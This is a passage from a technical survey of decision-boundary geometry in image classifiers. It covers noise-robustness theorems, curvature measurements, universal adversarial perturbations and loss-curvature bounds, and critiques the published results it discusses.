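The proof replaces the boundary with two balls of radius 1/κ, one on each side, that touch it at the point nearest the image. The far ball lies entirely in the other class, so any perturbation that reaches it changes the label, which gives the upper bound. The near ball lies entirely in the original class and contains the image, so a perturbation must leave it to change the label. This gives the lower bound.

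The rest is plane geometry. The shortest path inside S to the tangent plane makes an angle θ with the normal, and its length is r/cos θ. Following the same direction to a circle of radius 1/κ instead changes this length by a fraction of at most 2.25κr tan² θ if the circle curves away from the image, or 0.625κr tan² θ if it curves toward it. Theorem 1 limits 1/cos² θ to ζ₂d/m, and tan² θ is smaller than that. (The printed equation for the circle has sin θ where it should have sin² θ, but its solution is correct.)

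### Why the condition is so strict

The curvature condition becomes harder to meet as d/m grows because a perturbation inside S moves mostly parallel to the boundary. To get r closer, it also moves about √(d/m) r sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2. For s = √(d/m) r, this is κr²d/(2m), which is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d.

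Suppose the boundary is a sphere whose radius is 100 times its distance r from the image, so κr = 0.01. If the image is inside the sphere, a typical random direction reaches the boundary after about 14r, compared with 388r for a flat boundary in ImageNet's dimension. If the image is outside and the sphere contains the other class, a random direction practically never hits the boundary, because its component along the normal, v·n, would have to be more than 50 times its typical size. Fawzi and colleagues encountered this case in their 2015 experiments. They left out the noise measurements for classifiers that assigned one class to small pockets of the input space, because the distance to the boundary could be infinite.

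But κ measures only the boundary's largest curvature. Suppose the boundary curves as sharply as before, with κr = 0.01, but only in one direction, and is flat in all the others. A random perturbation of length √d r moves only about r in that direction, so the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about 0.5% of r. The √d estimate then holds almost exactly, although the theorem's condition fails badly. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and the effect of curvature on a typical random perturbation depends on the average curvature over all directions.

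### The 2016 test

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, with 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. They divided the measured ratio r_S/r by √(d/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the mean and standard deviation:

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/36 | m = d/64 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
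| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Much of the spread on MNIST comes from the random choice of subspace. At m = d/100, a single flat boundary would give 1.11 ± 0.32 on MNIST, 1.03 ± 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 ± 0.02 on ImageNet. The results for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are slightly higher, so their boundaries may curve away from the images a little, or the attack may be less accurate inside a subspace.

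The agreement is impressive, but the measurement method biases the results toward it. Fawzi and colleagues found both distances with an approach similar to DeepFool. Its first step inside S has length |f|/‖P∇f‖, where P projects onto S, and this is about √(d/m) times the first step in the full space, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is farther away than predicted, the attack takes more steps and the ratio rises. If the boundary is nearer, the attack steps past it and, without a line search, the measured ratio is still close to 1. The test is therefore better at ruling out boundaries that curve away from the image than boundaries that curve toward it.

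In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) later used a different attack, PGD, on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 ImageNet images and allowed it to change only a random subset of the pixel values. They plotted the attack's success rate against the ℓ2 limit ε for subsets of different sizes. When they multiplied ε by √(m/d), the curves almost coincided, as the square-root law predicts. Small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

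Under the ℓ∞ norm, the curves coincided when they multiplied ε by m/d instead. An ℓ∞ step changes a linear function by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a random 1% of the entries contributes about 1% of that sum. An attacker who can change only a random 1% of the pixel values therefore needs a perturbation about 100 times as large under ℓ∞, compared with about 10 times as large under ℓ2.

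### How far the theorem reaches

For noise in a single random direction, the 2016 theorem gives very little information about a real network. At m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the flat-boundary constants √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ are 0.31 and 33, so the upper bound is more than 100 times the lower one. On ImageNet, the curvature condition requires κr to be below about 10⁻⁹, so a ball touching the boundary must have a radius at least about a billion times the image's distance from the boundary.

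More classes make this worse. With 1,000 classes, the guaranteed probability of 1 − 4,008δ is positive only if δ is below about 0.00025. At δ = 0.0002, the guaranteed probability is only 20%, while √ζ₂ has grown to about 8,200 and κr has to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The theorem is more useful for larger subspaces. With 1,000 classes and m = 0.01d, choosing δ for a 95% probability guarantee gives √ζ₁ = 0.92 and √ζ₂ = 1.10. Corollary 1 then bounds r_S between 8 and 16 times r, a range that includes the predicted factor of 10. The corollary requires κr to be below about 0.0017, so the balls need a radius of at least 600 times r.

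Whether real networks satisfy even this condition is unknown, because Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ, which they consider difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices through randomly chosen images, each containing the minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries looked almost flat except where different classes met. Using the curvature of the boundaries in these slices, they found that one network would satisfy the condition even at m = 0.001d, but they acknowledge that this curvature is not the κ in the theorem.

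A slice along a random direction is unlikely to contain the sharpest bend. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices near a single image that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the chosen directions. ReLU networks also have kinks in their boundaries, and a single kink makes κ infinite because no ball can touch a sharp corner from the inside. The slices support the idea that boundaries are flat in most directions, which is enough to explain the experiment, but they don't show that the theorem applies.

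Dohmatob and colleagues prove a result that is easier to check, a lower bound on the fooling rate within a subspace. The bound depends on f/‖∇f‖ at each image (the length of DeepFool's first step) and on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace, both of which can be computed from test images. It also depends on how quickly the gradient changes or, for networks that are nearly linear around each image, on how far this linearity extends.

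### Other kinds of noise

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaced the balls with a condition that allows kinks. Near the image, the boundary must stay between two hyperplanes parallel to its tangent plane, at distances of (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image. The flat-boundary bounds then change only by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The condition must apply up to a distance from the image equal to the length of the noise, which is hundreds of times r for ImageNet, but the result still holds if a small share of points violate it.

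For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, the ratio between the noise size and the minimal ℓp distance is roughly

d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and w is the gradient at the nearest boundary point. If the entries of w are spread over many pixels, this is again of order √d for every p above 1. But if the classifier uses only one pixel, the ℓ∞ ratio is of order 1, because noise in the other pixels has no effect.

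Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and used it to predict how much ℓp noise VGG-19 tolerates on 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were accurate for every p they tested. They also applied the formula to quantization, which rounds pixel values to a few levels and acts much like uniform ℓ∞ noise. If an image's minimal ℓ∞ perturbation is 0.1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the formula allows rounding steps of about 32, which leaves 8 levels, or 3 bits per value. In a test on 8,000 images, most kept their label at about 3 bits.

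The formula was less accurate for noise added only to nearly white pixels. On images with many such pixels, VGG-19 tolerated more noise than the predicted upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the gradient there is not typical of the whole image.

### From errors in noise to adversarial distance

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to estimate the adversarial distance from the error rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The component of this noise along n is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy images crosses it, the distance is

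r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives r = 0.23. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

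Ford and colleagues compared the formula with distances found by PGD on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image, they found the noise level σ that produced a 1% error rate. Most results were close to the flat-boundary line, although each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which hides some of the variation. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rates in noise would suggest, and that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

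Individual images can differ from the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to that class, and a targeted attack found 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached a different class, "indri", at 0.024. If that boundary were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. The rate of noise errors toward one class can therefore be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest boundary.

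A second result in the same paper holds for any decision boundary. If a fraction μ of noisy copies is misclassified, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary attains this bound.

The inequality does not apply to the clean image. Suppose every point more than 5.71 from a clean CIFAR-10 image is an error and every closer point is correct. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors, and a typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from the nearest error. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, while the flat formula predicts 0.23.

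### Using one kind of robustness to infer the other

Errors under moderate noise are good evidence that small adversarial perturbations exist, at least for ordinary networks whose boundaries are nearly flat in most directions. The absence of errors is much weaker evidence of adversarial robustness. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%. Even if the boundary is flat, this only suggests that it is at least about 0.27 from the image. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.5 would produce about 3 errors in 10 million copies. Any practical number of random samples could also miss a small pocket of another class close to the image.

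Another weakness of inferring noise tolerance from an adversarial distance is that any error in the distance carries over. DeepFool's median distance on ResNet-50 was more than three times the smallest one found, so multiplying it by √d would overstate the network's noise tolerance by the same factor.

Training can also change the relationship between noise robustness and adversarial distance. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both improved both kinds of robustness, but noise training had more effect on noise robustness and adversarial training had more effect on adversarial distance. The adversarially trained model was the farthest from the flat-boundary line, with larger adversarial distances than expected from its noise errors.

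On MNIST, adversarial training even made a model less robust to random noise. The adversarially trained model, which resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, classified 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to threshold pixel values. Small changes to a pixel then usually have no effect, but larger ones can push it past the threshold.

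Noise tests are still a quick check for gradient masking because they use no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defenses that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A large reported gain in adversarial distance is suspect if the defense shows no gain in noise, though such a gain can occasionally be real, as with the MNIST model.

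## What measurements show about the shape of the boundary

The curvature κ in the noise theorem depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the decision boundary, so it is nearly impossible to measure on a real network. Measuring how the boundary bends in each direction at a single point is much easier.

### Curvature at a single point

Let c be the label of an image, let k be the class on the other side of the boundary, and let F = fₖ − f_c be the lead of k over c. F is negative on the image's side and zero on the boundary. At a boundary point z, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary, and the directions at right angles to it form the tangent space. For a tangent direction v of length 1, the boundary curvature is

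κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F(z)‖₂

where H is the Hessian of F, its matrix of second derivatives. The numerator is the rate at which the slope of F changes along v. Dividing by the gradient norm turns this into the bending of the boundary itself, and it also means that multiplying all the logits by a constant changes nothing. The reciprocal 1/κ(v) is the radius of curvature in the plane of v and the normal.

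The ellipse from the earlier examples has H = diag(2, 8). At its tip (2, 0), the gradient is (4, 0) and the only tangent direction is (0, 1), so the curvature is 8/4 = 2, as before. At (0, 1), the curvature is 2/8 = 0.25.

In d dimensions the tangent space has d − 1 dimensions. To find the directions in which the boundary bends most, researchers compute the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇F(z)‖₂, with P = I − nnᵀ and n = ∇F(z)/‖∇F(z)‖₂

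where P removes the component of a vector along the normal. One eigenvalue belongs to the normal and is always zero. The other d − 1 are the principal curvatures, and their eigenvectors are the principal directions. Restricted to the tangent space, this matrix is known as the shape operator (up to a choice of sign). A boundary point of a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature.

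With F defined this way, positive curvature means the boundary bends toward the image and partly wraps around it, as the ellipse does for a point inside. Negative curvature means the boundary bends away. Swapping c and k reverses the sign of every curvature, so the same boundary point has opposite curvatures for images on opposite sides of the boundary.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, every second derivative is zero, so the formula gives a curvature of zero. All the bending happens at the kinks between regions, where the Hessian does not exist. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, describe the boundary of such a network as a set of flat pieces and measure its bending by the angle θ between neighboring pieces:

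cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖₂ ‖α′‖₂)

Here α and α′ are the gradients of F in the two regions. How sharply the boundary bends depends only on their directions, so a network with gradients of any size can have a nearly flat boundary or a sharply bent one.

Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that the boundary of a two-layer ReLU network with perpendicular first-layer weights bends more sharply where few units are active. Crossing a kink switches one unit on or off, which adds or removes one term in the gradient. If k equally weighted units are active and one more switches on, the boundary turns by an angle whose tangent is 1/√k. That is 45 degrees for k = 1 but less than 6 degrees for k = 100. (Their printed formula leaves out the squares and a square root, so it gives 60 degrees for k = 1.)

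Nobody can list all the flat pieces of a large network, so researchers use one of two workarounds. The first replaces the Hessian with a finite difference, comparing the gradients at two points a small distance h apart:

Hv ≈ (∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)) / h

On a ReLU network, a finite-difference estimate of curvature depends on the step size h. The estimate is zero if no kink lies between the two points. If exactly one does, halving h doubles the estimate as long as the kink stays between them. A larger h averages the bending over many kinks, which is probably more relevant to an attack that moves that far.

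The other workaround is to train a network with smooth units. Paiton and colleagues used the ELU, which resembles the ReLU but levels off smoothly for negative inputs, and reported little effect on accuracy. They call it twice differentiable, although its second derivative jumps at zero. But its first derivative is continuous, so the Hessian captures the bending that it would miss in a ReLU network.

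### Connected regions and mostly flat boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the first broad set of measurements in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), which they published in 2018 as *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*. They began by asking whether all the inputs with one label form a single connected region or many separate ones.

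Their search starts with the straight line between two inputs that have the same label. If part of the line leaves the region with that label, the search takes the midpoint, moves it to the nearest point in the region if necessary, and repeats this for each half. On CaffeNet, the search found a path within the region for every pair they tried, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. One endpoint was always an ImageNet validation image, and the other was a second image with the same label, an image of another class perturbed to get that label, or random noise perturbed to get it.

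This result is surprising for the perturbed noise, which looks nothing like the class. It suggests that adversarial examples belong to the same large region as the ordinary images with that label. But the search only checks sampled points along each path, so it could miss a narrow gap, and 3,000 successes can't rule out small isolated pockets elsewhere.

The classification regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

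Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of LeNet and Network in Network at the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. At a typical point, most principal curvatures were close to zero, and only a few were large. Depth alone could have produced a much more curved boundary. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) showed that some deep networks with random weights compute functions whose curvature grows exponentially with the number of layers.

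This supports the flat-boundary explanation of random noise, which only requires the boundary to be flat on average over directions. It also explains why the two-dimensional slices from 2016 looked so flat: a random direction has only a small component along the few directions in which the boundary curves.

The curved directions were similar for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved principal directions from 100 training images, extracted the 200 directions that best summarized them, and called the space they span S. The boundary near unseen images was also far more curved along the leading directions than along random ones. Drawn as images, the leading directions are small striped patches.

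S covers 200 of 3,072 dimensions, so a random vector should have about √(200/3,072) = 0.25 of its length in S. They compared this with other kinds of vectors:

| Vector | Share of length in S, LeNet | Share of length in S, Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Spatial gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

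About 40% of a DeepFool perturbation's squared length therefore lies in 6.5% of the dimensions. Noise inside S also changed LeNet's label much more often than noise of the same size perpendicular to S. The difference between two images lies mostly outside S, which fits the finding that straight lines between images of one class usually stay in that class's region. The directions in which the network is sensitive are thus largely the directions in which its boundary bends.

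### Detecting perturbed images from the sign

The few large curvatures were unevenly split between positive and negative. Near natural images, the mean curvature was usually negative, so the boundary bent away from the image on average. This fits the 2016 noise experiment, in which the boundaries of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were slightly farther away than flat boundaries would have been.

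Part of the asymmetry between positive and negative curvatures may come from measuring them at the boundary point nearest each image. If that point is at distance r from the image, positive curvatures there cannot exceed 1/r, though negative ones have no such limit, because a sharper positive bend would bring another part of the boundary closer to the image.

Fawzi and colleagues used the asymmetry to detect adversarial examples. A DeepFool perturbation takes an image just across the boundary, to where the same bend has the opposite sign. The sign of the mean curvature correctly separated original from perturbed images in 96% to 97% of cases on LeNet and 93% to 94% on Network in Network. (The row labels in their table have the signs the wrong way round compared with the text.)

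Computing every principal curvature is too slow for ImageNet, so the detector averages vᵀPHPv/‖∇F‖₂ over random directions v and over all the alternative classes. It evaluates this at the input, which avoids searching for the boundary. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. It can also predict the original label of a perturbed image by choosing the class with the most positive curvature. This prediction was correct for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

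Doubling the length of DeepFool's perturbations lowered the detector's accuracy, and making them five times as long lowered it further, because the image then lay too far past the boundary. Anyone who knows about the detector can lengthen perturbations in the same way, so it is more useful as evidence about the boundary's geometry than as a defense.

### Why one perturbation can fool many images

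In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) offer two geometric explanations for why short universal perturbations exist, one for flat boundaries and one for curved ones. To simplify the formulas, they assume every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary.

In the flat model, what matters is whether the normals at different images are correlated. If they all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, a random vector of length ρ in that subspace has a component of about ρ/√m along a typical normal. It therefore needs a length of order √m, compared with √d for a random vector in the whole space. Theorem 1 makes this precise, and allows a small part ξ of each normal to lie outside the subspace. For at least a share 1 − δ of the images, either x + v or x − v gets a new label, for some v with

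‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ))

where e is 2.718. For a linear classifier with ten classes, all the normals lie in nine dimensions. The theorem then guarantees a vector of length 25 for 80% of images, whereas random noise in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would need a length of about 220 to do the same.

The theorem has to allow both signs because a step that moves an image on one side of a flat boundary toward it moves an image on the other side away. With two balanced classes and a linear classifier, a single vector can therefore fool only half of the images. The normals to deep networks' decision boundaries also spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model can't fully explain how short universal perturbations are.

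The curved model doesn't require the normals to agree. If the boundary wraps around an image, moving sideways in either direction will eventually cross it. Suppose that, in some plane containing the normal, the boundary follows a circle of radius 50, and the image lies inside the circle at distance 1 from the boundary. Moving at right angles to the normal crosses the circle after √(2 × 50 − 1), or about 10 units, but would never cross a flat boundary.

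Theorem 2 assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary curves toward nearly all images along most directions. Let κ be the lower limit on this curvature in the theorem's condition, and let β be the share of directions that violate it. Then a single vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

fools at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 34. The first term covers the risk that the vector points partly away from the boundary, and it shrinks as m grows. So a larger subspace helps in the curved model, as long as the boundary is equally curved throughout, but hurts in the flat one. (The paper describes the condition as a disk of radius 1/κ. Its quadratic approximation omits the usual factor of ½, so the radius is really 1/(2κ), and κ = 0.01 corresponds to the circle of radius 50.)

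The proof shows that *random* vectors from the subspace should work. To test this on LeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the projected Hessians at the boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in this subspace was clearly positive when m was small. They then drew random vectors from the subspace, one fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the network on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of the validation images, about as many as the DeepFool-based algorithm did with at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

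Different universal perturbations can be almost perpendicular to one another because the shared subspace has room for many. This may be why retraining a network on a few of them helps so little. The most curved directions for LeNet were close to those for Network in Network, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

The 85% is strong evidence that curvature identifies good universal perturbations, but weaker evidence that curvature makes them work. DeepFool's perturbations approximately follow the normals, and over 60% of their length lay in the shared curved directions, so a random vector from the curved subspace is probably also better aligned with the normals than ordinary noise is. The poorer results from the subspace of normals suggest that this alignment doesn't fully explain the 85%, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of alignment from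 that of curvature.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues (November 2026) measured both the distance to the boundary and its curvature in directions that matter to an attack, using their search for the closest boundary points in perpendicular directions. The search keeps pixel values within the allowed range. Two earlier studies clipped the pixels afterward, which changes the directions of the vectors. When Paiton and colleagues checked the effect of clipping on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors remained exactly perpendicular.

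They compared networks trained normally with networks trained adversarially at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Their accuracy figures imply how many of the 100 CIFAR-10 test images had a boundary within a given ℓ2 distance along the first and the tenth direction:

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
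| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, even the tenth direction reached a boundary within 0.25 for 89 images. The search found all 50 directions for every image. The distance to the boundary grew less than proportionally with the number of directions, and most of the growth came in the first few.

Finding 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close to an image is good evidence that the boundary bends. In a ten-class dataset, an image's class has only nine boundaries with other classes. If all nine were flat, an exact search without pixel limits would cover all their normals in at most nine directions, and any further perpendicular direction would run parallel to every boundary and never reach one. An inexact search could find somewhat more than nine, but flat boundaries can't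 easily explain 50.

To see what happens between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace those 50 span and searched for the boundary along each. The distances varied little, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two of the original directions. They take this as evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. But they counted only boundary points that were valid images, which left as little as 40% of the sampled directions on the ordinary network. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside the pixel range, so the reported distances are probably biased downward.

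The curvature measurements used 50 of the images and the first ten directions for each. Projecting the shape operator onto a subspace gives a smaller matrix, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures within that subspace. On the ordinary network, the boundary was more curved at adversarial points than at points between two test images, and more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones.

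Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near adversarial points. In random subspaces, the networks with and without adversarial training differed much less, so sampling only random directions would have missed most of the effect. A smaller test on a Wide ResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions each, gave similar results. Adversarial training also changed which classes were nearby. The mix of wrong labels around an image became more even for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50, but for only six on the Wide ResNet.

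### A disputed correction

Paiton and colleagues state that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, including the one at the start of this account, PHP/‖∇F‖₂. Their evidence comes from tests on spheres of radius r, whose principal curvatures are all 1/r. They used dimensions 2, 5 and 10 and radii 0.1, 1 and 10, and averaged the error over the eigenvalues. Their own method was essentially exact, while the formula from *Exponential expressivity* had errors of up to 5.

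All nine errors equal 1/r divided by the dimension, which is exactly the error that results from counting the normal's zero eigenvalue as a principal curvature. The other eigenvalues are correct, so leaving out the zero removes the error. In 3,072 dimensions, including it would change the average by only 0.03%. Their derivation also contains the same expression, the Hessian applied to tangent vectors and divided by the gradient norm, before they rewrite it in other coordinates.

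They are right to object to a second formula. Moosavi Dezfooli, in his 2019 thesis, and Fawzi and colleagues both write the projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without dividing the gradient by its length. This is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. Both works describe it as a projection, so the code may well have normalized the gradient, in which case the published measurements still hold.

### Negative on average, positive where it counts

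On ordinary networks, Paiton and colleagues found mostly negative mean curvature near natural images. This can be compatible with an explanation of universal perturbations that depends on positive curvature, because an average over 3,071 directions can be negative even if curvature is positive in a small subspace. If 100 directions had a curvature of +1 and the rest −0.05, the mean would be −0.016, and the 100 directions could still supply universal perturbations. The team that proposed the positive-curvature explanation had also found a negative average.

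The curvature was also mostly negative *within* the adversarial subspaces, which is harder to reconcile. But those subspaces differ for each image, and the search chose them for short distances to the boundary, whereas the universal-perturbation study chose directions for positive curvature shared by many images. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of subspace on the same network.

The sign of the curvature also needs checking. Paiton and colleagues define positive curvature as bending toward the input. However, they compute it from the correct class's lead, which falls on the way to the boundary, while the function in their sphere test rises outward. If the last coordinate axis points along the gradient, their printed formula gives a sphere around the image negative curvature. Unless their code compensates, the "negative" boundaries wrap around the image. That would fit well with 50 close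 perpendicular directions, but it would contradict the asymmetry that Fawzi and colleagues used for detection. The findings about the amount of curvature, including the effect of adversarial training, do not depend on the sign.

### How much boundary there is

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (March 2026) measures the extent of the boundary instead of its bending. In d dimensions, the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and its "volume" A corresponds to the length of a curve in the plane. Weyl's tube formula from 1939 relates A to the volume of all the points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface:

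V(ε) = 2εA + terms in ε³, ε⁵ and so on

Only the later terms depend on curvature, so for small ε the share of random points within ε of the boundary is nearly proportional to A.

To estimate this share, the method samples 100,000 points and counts those whose label changes after a fast-gradient-sign step, with ε between 0.0003 and 0.003. It can sample from the whole space of valid images, from small cubes around the training images, or from cubes around boundary points on the lines between training images of different classes.

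The step uses ℓ∞ distance, while Weyl's formula uses ℓ2. According to a theorem in the paper, the ratio of the ℓ2 to the ℓ∞ distance from a point to a random hyperplane approaches 0.8 in high dimensions. This is impossible, because the ℓ2 distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance. The correct ratio is larger by a factor of √d, or about 44 in total on CIFAR-10. The missing factor is the same for all networks on a dataset, so comparisons between them remain valid, provided their gradients are spread over the pixels to a similar degree.

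The experiments varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. For convolutional networks on three datasets, the boundary volume near the training images reached a low point at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The volume between the classes generally rose as dropout increased. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

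A boundary can have a small volume and very high curvature, as a tiny sphere does, or a large volume and no curvature, as several parallel flat sheets do. On MNIST, the estimated volume near the training images grew faster than linearly with ε, which the paper attributes to curvature. Measuring V(ε) at many values of ε could in principle recover the curvature terms, but the paper leaves this for future work.

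## Why lower loss curvature goes with larger distances

Paiton and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. Adversarial training also flattens the loss around the images. For a fixed network and a correctly labeled image, the loss ℓ(x) depends only on the input, and the loss curvature is the set of eigenvalues of its Hessian H.

### How the two curvatures are related

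With two classes, let F again be the lead of the wrong class over the correct one, and let p be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. The usual loss is log(1 + e^F), and its derivatives are

∇ℓ = p ∇F

H = p ∇²F + p(1 − p) ∇F∇Fᵀ

The first term of H comes from the bending of F. The second comes from the logarithm and exponential in the loss, and it acts only along the gradient. At a boundary point, a tangent direction v is perpendicular to the gradient, so the second term vanishes and

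vᵀHv / ‖∇ℓ‖₂ = vᵀ∇²F v / ‖∇F‖₂ = κ(v)

Along the boundary, then, the loss curvature divided by the gradient norm equals the boundary curvature. In the direction of the gradient, however, the loss can curve even if the boundary is flat. For the two-pixel image, F = −0.7 and p = 0.33. The boundary is a straight line, but the loss has a gradient norm of 1.66 and its Hessian has a largest eigenvalue of 5.5.

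Unlike the boundary, the loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying both logits by 10 doesn't change any label or distance, but it lowers the largest eigenvalue at this image to 2.3. Multiplying them by 100 lowers it to almost zero. Low loss curvature can therefore simply mean that the network is very confident.

### Bounds for a quadratic loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived bounds that connect loss curvature with the minimal perturbation. They consider two classes and assume that the loss is quadratic near the image:

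ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient at x. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold, which is log 2 for the loss above. Let M be the loss margin, the amount by which the loss at x is below the threshold. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which we assume is nonnegative, and let u be its unit eigenvector.

For the lower bound, consider any perturbation r of ℓ2 length α. The linear term g·r is at most ‖g‖α, and the quadratic term is at most ½να². To change the label, the two together must add at least M to the loss:

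‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ M

Solving this for α gives the shortest length that could be enough:

α ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νM/‖g‖²) − 1)

The upper bound comes from trying one particular direction, along u, with the sign that makes the loss rise. The slope in that direction is |g·u| and the curvature is ν, so the loss reaches the threshold at

α = (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νM/(g·u)²) − 1)

The minimal perturbation can't be longer than this. The upper bound differs from the lower bound only in having |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The two are equal when the gradient is parallel to u, that is, when the steepest direction is also the most curved one.

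Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and u at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 on an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The table gives the bounds for both cosines, with gradient norm 1 and loss margin 1:

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 |
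|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Both bounds decrease as curvature increases, so for the same gradient and margin, a more curved loss reaches the threshold at a smaller distance. The bounds are fairly tight at high curvature, even with a cosine of 0.43.

If F became nearly linear during fine-tuning, that would explain the higher cosine afterward. The term p ∇²F in the formula for H would then be small, and the remaining term is curved only along the gradient.

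The 2018 paper also gives simplified bounds:

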